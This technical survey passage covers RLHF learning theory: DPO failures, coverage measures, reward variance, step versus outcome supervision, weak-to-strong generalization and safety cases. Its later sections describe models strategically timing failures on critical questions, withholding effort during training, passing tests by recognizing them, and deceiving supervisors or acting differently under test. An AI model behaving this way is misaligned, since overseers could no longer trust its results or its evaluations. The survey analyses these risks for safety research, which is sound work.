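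Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, question whether DPO would ever return the policy in that counterexample. They also show that DPO can fail even with perfect coverage if the policy class can't represent the optimum. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, the base model gives each a third of the time, and a single parameter raises the first response's probability while lowering the second's. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO makes the first more likely and so makes the second, which is the best, less likely. At β = 2, the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.88.

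*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* gives another reason for RLHF's advantage. In its linear setting, RLHF's bound depends on the number of reward features, while DPO's depends on the number of policy features. RLHF therefore does better with limited data if rewards are simpler than policies.

To test their explanation, Song and colleagues modified DPO by adding a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses. In summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%. The penalty helped in both experiments, but neither varied the dataset's coverage, so they don't show that poor coverage caused DPO's lower scores.

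### Fresh labels

Online DPO also collects new labels on the current policy's responses. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) attribute its advantage to a feedback loop. If the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the policy towards the target. The next batch then covers the target better, which makes the next update more accurate.

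Coverage can be measured by C, the smallest number for which the target policy's features vary at most C times as much as the sampling policy's in every direction. For linear softmax policies with weights of length at most R, reaching an error ε in the weights takes at least about C/ε² preference labels on responses sampled from the base model in the worst case. Online DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε). With C = 10,000, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is a million labels compared with 46,000, ignoring constants. Online DPO still needs about C labels in its first batch, so the number of labels it needs still depends on the base model's coverage.

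In their summarization experiment, online DPO improved over five rounds, while offline DPO stopped improving after one pass over the data and then got worse. But each online round added new labels, while the offline run reused those from the first round, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better coverage from the effect of more data.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that a model's own responses are not always better training data than existing ones. They trained three models with DPO on responses from either a public dataset or the model itself, and the same preference model judged both sets. The table gives changes in length-controlled win rate, in percentage points.

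| Model | Round 1: public data | Round 1: own responses | Round 2 after public data: public data | Round 2 after public data: own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Zephyr gained more from public data at first and more from its own responses later. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Mistral-Base learned more from the responses of a much stronger Qwen model than from its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better with their own. Coverage is a plausible explanation because a weak model rarely writes the responses it should learn to give, and a stronger model's data may contain them. But neither study measured coverage, and the results give this explanation little support because it could be fitted afterwards to whichever data worked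 better.

### Estimating coverage for a real dataset

If the base model wrote the labelled responses, a developer can compute π/π_base for any response by dividing the policy's probability by the base model's. For data from unknown or mixed sources, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests training a classifier to distinguish the data from the policy's output and deriving the ratio from the classifier's predictions. It also recommends the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of examples divided by C_π. If 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of 500, C_π is about 20.

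For whole responses, these ratios quickly become extremely large. An average ratio is at least the exponential of the average log ratio, so C_π is at least e^KL. In Song and colleagues' summarization experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, DPO reached a KL divergence of 44.9 from its reference model, so C_π relative to that model was at least 3 × 10^19. With the added KL penalty, C_π was still at least 6 × 10^11, yet both models won more than 40% of their comparisons. C_π ranked the two methods correctly, but a developer could have got the same ranking from the KL divergence alone.

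Feature-based measures give smaller values because data on one response can also cover similar responses. The squared elliptical bonus, for example, measures how poorly the labelled data cover the direction of a new response's feature vector. Kim and colleagues' coefficient is another feature-based measure, but they don't measure it in their main experiments.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the usual coefficients depend on unknown optimal parameters. Their bound instead uses gradients at the learned parameters. It requires the labelled comparisons to give information about every direction in which the weights can move. Each comparison adds at most one direction, so 33,000 comparisons cannot cover 4 billion trainable weights. The measure could work for a last layer with 4,096 weights.

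No one appears to have computed a coverage coefficient for several public preference datasets and checked whether it predicts which dataset produces the best model. The DEPO experiments compared feature coverage for only two methods, which is too few to test a prediction.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public datasets by simpler measures. Dataset size predicted performance poorly on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. A reward model trained on 10,000 examples from one safety dataset scored higher than one trained on 140,000 examples from an older dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Different datasets did best on chat, reasoning and safety, which suggests that relevance to the intended use matters more than size.

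They also tested a diversity score, which measures how dissimilar the two responses in each pair are. With the number of examples fixed, training on the most dissimilar pairs often helped a 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference for models with a billion parameters or more. The score doesn't estimate concentrability because it doesn't compare the data with any policy, so a pair can score high even when both responses are unlike anything the trained model will write.

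## Using these measures to design feedback and oversight

### How accurate a reward model has to be

RewardBench and similar tests measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks in the right order. Accuracy doesn't measure the gap between the scores, but policy-gradient training depends on it. Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. One reward model scores the better response 1 and the worse one 0, while another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are perfectly accurate, but at the same learning rate the first changes the policy 50 times as fast.

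In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score over the policy's own responses. It is 0.25 for the first reward model above and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least on the order of V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over prompts. The theorem covers any language model that chooses tokens with a softmax, but it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient then also grows slowly.

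In their main experiment, they used ArmoRM, a public reward model, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of responses from the policy (Pythia-2.8B) and UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's score differences without changing its rankings. They put all the scores on a common scale. The table shows three of the trained models and the original and compressed versions of ArmoRM.

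| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, a trained reward model could even work better than ArmoRM itself, but this advantage faded and longer training risked overoptimization. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, but this means little because there were only six reward models and one was built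 to be accurate and slow.

The theorem predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. From the highest variance in the table to the lowest, the lower bound on training time grows by a factor of only 1.8. A developer can also compensate for uniformly compressed scores by raising the learning rate, and GRPO largely compensates for them automatically by dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Neither adjustment helps if the reward model distinguishes only between responses that the policy never writes.

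Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increases in the reward it assigned, but these gains did not carry over to the true reward. For best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of outputs, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Developers who plan to use policy gradients should check both accuracy and variance on samples from the policy they will train.

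### Judging steps or only outcomes

In the idealized reasoning problems of Xu and colleagues, feedback on each step reduced the number of attempts exponentially. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for data that a developer has already collected. They turn outcome labels into step labels:

1. Fit a function that scores each step, so that the scores of a solution's steps add up to its total reward.
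2. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards on a second batch of solutions.
3. Run any learning algorithm designed for step rewards.

For solutions of H steps, the error in the estimated average reward of a policy π is at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of labelled solutions, and R is a class of reward functions that contains the true one. C is the largest value, over all situations and actions, of the probability that π reaches the situation and takes the action, divided by the probability that the process that generated the data does so.

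It is surprising that totals are enough, because the fitted scores could be too high on one step and too low on another, so that the errors cancel in the data but not under a new policy. The proof rules this out for situations that the data reach often. What follows a situation does not depend on what came before it, so large errors that cancel along one path would fail to cancel when a different beginning leads to the same situation.

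Suppose a robot passes through 20 rooms and can leave each one by the left or right door, both of which lead to the same next room. The data come from random choices, and the new policy always goes left. The ratio for the whole path is 2²⁰, about a million, but C is only 2. For a language model, the situation is the entire text so far, so different beginnings never lead to the same situation, and C is also about a million after 20 such choices. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C essentially reduces to the whole-response ratio for models that generate text token by token. The result may still be useful for agents if what happens next depends on the current state of their files and not on the history of edits.

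Even if C is 2, the bound gives an unrealistically large number of labels. With 20 steps and a log-covering number of 21,700 for the last-layer reward model, an error of 0.1 takes about 35 billion labelled solutions, ignoring constants.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects its own data. It shows that outcome rewards are enough if some data distribution, which the learner need not know, covers every policy well. But it also constructs a two-step problem with d features in which learning from outcomes takes a number of attempts exponential in d, while learning from step rewards takes only about d²/ε². This differs from the offline result because of coverage. Step labels are most valuable when the model rarely completes a good solution, and become less so as the data contain more of them.

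A developer can also estimate step rewards by restarting the model from a partial solution and measuring how often it succeeds. Jia and colleagues prove that the change in success rate is a valid step reward, but the success rate itself can favour the wrong policy. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with approach A or approach B. After A, it succeeds 90% of the time, whatever it does next. After B, it chooses at random between a step that always succeeds and one that always fails. Its overall success rate is 70%.

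- If the developer adds up success rates, A earns 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, while B followed by the good step earns only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.
- If the developer adds up changes, A earns 0.2 + 0 = 0.2, and B followed by the good step earns −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. This is the right order, because the changes always add up to the final success rate minus 0.7.

Learned step scores have a similar problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives log q as a possible reward for a step, where q is the probability a process reward model assigns to the step being correct. If q is 0.95 for every step, the rewards total −0.51 for a ten-step solution and −1.03 for a twenty-step one, which favours leaving steps out. Using q itself as the reward would give totals of 9.5 and 19, which favours padding. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that process feedback can produce overly long reasoning unless developers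 add a constraint on the whole solution.

The textbook also warns that rewarding a model for plausible steps may teach it to sound correct while making it less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore tries to add step scores to GRPO while keeping the reliability of a checked final answer.

Recent evidence suggests that outcome labels can be enough to train a judge of steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read a solution, label each step and predict whether the final answer is correct. The reward depends only on this last prediction. With 3,200 labelled solutions, the model reached an F1 score of 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning. It beat every trained process reward model in the comparison and GPT-5.4-Instruct, but not the older o1-mini. This doesn't test Jia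 and colleagues' theorem, because the Qwen model had probably already learned a good deal about checking mathematics. The judge's high score also doesn't show that a policy trained on its labels would improve.

### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker judge

In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels produced by the much weaker GPT-2. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on many tasks without seeing any true labels, though it struggled with chess puzzles and reward modelling. *weak to strong generalization*, a LessWrong post, explains that this is puzzling because a strong model given enough data should learn to imitate the weak one, including its mistakes.

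Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ judge's error − misfit,

where the student is the strong model and the misfit is its average squared disagreement with the weak judge. For example, two paraphrases of an answer both deserve a score of 0.5, but the judge gives them 0.9 and 0.3. The student can only give paraphrases equal scores, so its closest fit is 0.6 for both. The judge's squared error is 0.10, the misfit is 0.09 and the student's error is 0.01. The student has removed the inconsistency and kept the judge's average bias of 0.1. If the judge had given both paraphrases 0.7, the misfit would be zero and the student would copy the whole error.

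The proof is geometric and assumes that the student's possible functions form a convex set, so any average of two of them is also in the set. The trained student is the point in this set closest to the judge. If the true function is also in the set, the angle at the student between the judge and the truth is at least 90 degrees, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality. The set is convex when only the last linear layer is trained, but generally not when all the weights are. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with cross-entropy. If the set isn't convex, they use mixtures of k strong models and add an error term that shrinks as k grows.

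The bound depends on the assumption that the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the student had the worse representation, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. Disagreement between a model and its judge therefore doesn't show which is right.

They also used the bound to choose among eight students trained by different judges to predict a molecular property. The bound ranked the students almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.93, although their errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple formula allows. A second version of the theorem explains such excesses with extra terms for limited data and an imperfect student. But a developer needs true labels to calculate the judge's error, and could use the same labels to test each student directly.

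For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a condition called expansion. Roughly, it requires the texts that the weak teacher labels correctly to have enough close neighbours, such as paraphrases, that the teacher labels wrongly. A student that usually gives neighbours the same label can't copy many of the teacher's mistakes without contradicting some of its correct labels.

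An experiment tested this on film reviews with a very crude teacher, which labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible" and negative if it occurred less often. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text model. The table shows the worst of five runs, for reviews that the teacher labelled.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Student's disagreement with teacher | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
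|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net reduction in mistakes on positive ones. The bound allowed for this difference. But Lang and colleagues estimated expansion with a random search that can miss the worst case, so the values in the bound column aren't strict guarantees. Their calculation also used true labels.

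Later theory supports the distinction between inconsistent and consistent mistakes. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) studies how quickly error falls as data grows. If the teacher's error comes mainly from sensitivity to its training sample, a student with the right size and regularization can always improve on the teacher's rate. If the error comes mainly from bias, the student can improve on that rate only in some settings, and never when the teacher is optimally tuned.

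Experiments show that the approach can work but leave its limits unclear. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) lets the strong model decide when to use a weak label, which helped in all its experiments. However, the weak and strong models differed only in size, not in their ability to plan or reason. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) cautions that a strong model can imitate errors that are easy to learn and can also inherit the weak model's misalignment.

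A weak judge may do better by criticizing an answer than by scoring it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weak model improved a stronger one at inference time and over several epochs of training. The critic doesn't have to solve the task, but its comments must not mislead the stronger model. Xu and colleagues' guarantee for verbal feedback has a similar condition.

### When judges share a mistake

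The RLHF guarantees assume that labels are noisy signals of the true reward. If many judges make the same mistake, the labels reflect a different reward and the realizability assumption fails. Collecting more labels won't fix this.

Suppose the base model gives a correct answer 80% of the time and a persuasive wrong one 20% of the time. On 95% of prompts, judges prefer the correct answer in 80% of comparisons. On the other 5%, they prefer the wrong answer in 70% of comparisons. The developer trains with β = 0.1 and, to be cautious, lowers the reward model's estimate of the favoured answer's advantage by two standard errors, or to zero if the result would be negative. The table shows what happens on the 5% of prompts where judges usually prefer the wrong answer, if exactly 70% of the labels there are wrong.

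| Comparisons on affected prompts | Cautious estimate of the wrong answer's advantage | Probability of the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 99.9% |

Caution protects the developer only while labels are scarce. With 10,000 comparisons, the usual checks also look good. The reward model agrees with 79.5% of new judgements, the most any model can reach with these judges. The share of correct answers rises from 80% to 95% overall, even though it falls from 80% to almost zero on the affected prompts. Only evidence from outside the labels, such as an expert's check or the later consequences of an answer, would reveal the problem.

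*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the same danger. A reward model trained on flawed judgements can give high scores to subtly wrong or manipulative answers, and so train a language model to deceive its supervisors.

In a discussion of UK AISI's alignment agenda, Geoffrey Irving proposes a weaker assumption about judges, that they are wrong on an unknown share ε of questions. An oversight procedure would then check whether errors on that share of questions could reverse its conclusion, and report uncertainty if so. For example, with 100 equally weighted questions, no five mistakes could reverse a 60–40 majority, but a single mistake could reverse a conclusion that needs all 100 answers to be "yes". Another participant doubts that this can be formalized in general, because in a detailed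 enough model every human error is systematic.

### When failures are not random

Learning-theory guarantees usually promise success in a share 1 − ε of cases. UK AISI objects that a sufficiently advanced model "could strategically control the failures", which standard theory treats as random. Suppose a guarantee limits a model's error rate to 0.1%, and one question in 100,000 is critical, in that a wrong answer would cause serious harm. A million questions then include ten critical ones, and the guarantee allows 1,000 errors. If errors are unrelated to importance, the expected number of critical errors is 0.01. But a model that chose when to fail could get all ten critical questions wrong and still meet the guarantee. An attacker who picks the prompts could have the same effect.

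A low average error rate doesn't guarantee a low error rate on rare critical questions, which is another coverage problem. If the average error rate is ε and critical questions make up a share q of the test distribution, the error rate on them can be as high as ε/q, or 100% if that is smaller. If one question in 100,000 is critical, ε would have to be one in ten million to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% on critical questions. Testing critical questions separately takes far fewer questions. If the model answers about 300 of them without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on them is at most 1%. This works only if the developer knows which questions are critical and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test.

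Regret bounds have the same weakness. A total regret of 10 over a million responses is excellent on average but permits ten complete failures. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* therefore poses the open problem of whether developers could limit what a system can do when it fails, let it abstain from unsafe questions without losing too much useful feedback, or apply online training to proposed actions before the system carries them out. Another open problem is finding regret bounds that remain useful when some mistakes are irreversible.

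Developers also measure coverage on the responses a model samples, so a model can distort the measurement by deliberately withholding effort during training, which UK AISI calls exploration hacking.

### Coverage of reward hacks

A base model that often produces good responses may also often produce responses that exploit the reward. Suppose 2% of its attempts at a programming problem are correct, and another 10% pass the tests only by recognizing them. Pass@16 as measured by the tests is then 87%, but the chance that at least one of the 16 attempts is correct is only 28%. If best-of-N accepts any passing program, the program it selects is a hack 83% of the time.

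Training makes this worse. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the exact optimum produces hacks 83% of the time and correct programs 17% of the time, because both earn the same reward. Without a penalty, a pass-or-fail reward can increase the share of responses that pass the tests while making the correct program rarer than it was before training. In Huang and colleagues' one-prompt setting, with one correct program, one hack and a very large number of failing programs, the hack's logit initially rises five times as fast as the correct program's. By the time 95% of responses pass, the correct program's probability has fallen from 2% to 0.14%.

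Rare hacks matter more in training than in best-of-N sampling. If a hack appears once in 10,000 responses, a best-of-16 sample will include it 0.16% of the time. A training run with 320,000 responses, as in Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics experiment, would include it about 32 times, and reinforcement learning could then make it common.

A high pass@N is therefore a good sign only if the passing responses are ones the developer wants. Reading a sample of passing responses before training would reveal common hacks but probably miss rare ones. UK AISI adds that developers typically fix the hacks they find, which may leave the ones that are hardest to detect. It also cites work by Baker and colleagues in which some ways of supervising a model's reasoning led to reward hacking that was increasingly hard to spot.

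### What guarantees can add to a safety argument

Despite these problems, the theory can still help in designing feedback, in ways that don't depend on the constants in the bounds. Foster and colleagues treat labels separately from samples, which is helpful when expert judgements are expensive and computation is cheap. Coverage theory also identifies the distribution on which to test a reward model. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. The same theory gives a reason not to rely on a fixed dataset.

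UK AISI wants to use guarantees more directly, in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its alignment team focuses on "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that training will give a model a specified property, such as honesty, if there is enough data, training time and model capacity. The team argues that experiments on current models may not be strong enough evidence about future ones, and that full formal verification may be unachievable. A safety case would include an asymptotic guarantee alongside tests of the model's behaviour and internals and evidence that training converges in practice.

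The team admits that such safety cases are still far off. In debate, one of its main proposals, AI systems argue for and against an answer before a judge. A dishonest debater can sometimes quickly construct an argument that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. Guarantees for methods like debate usually concern the equilibrium of a game, which training may not reach. UK AISI also lists as an open question whether complexity measures such as the local learning coefficient can predict changes in a model's honesty during training.

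Under the team's sketch of a safety case for debate, a developer would have to show that training taught the systems to play the game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that behaviour stays similar after deployment, and that being correct most of the time is sufficient. The average-case problem arises in the last claim, which is plausible for research assistance in which people check each result and a single error does little harm. The claim fails where one dishonest answer could cause a catastrophe. UK AISI notes that even in low-stakes work, when many solutions are correct, a misaligned model could repeatedly choose the ones that make later harm easier.
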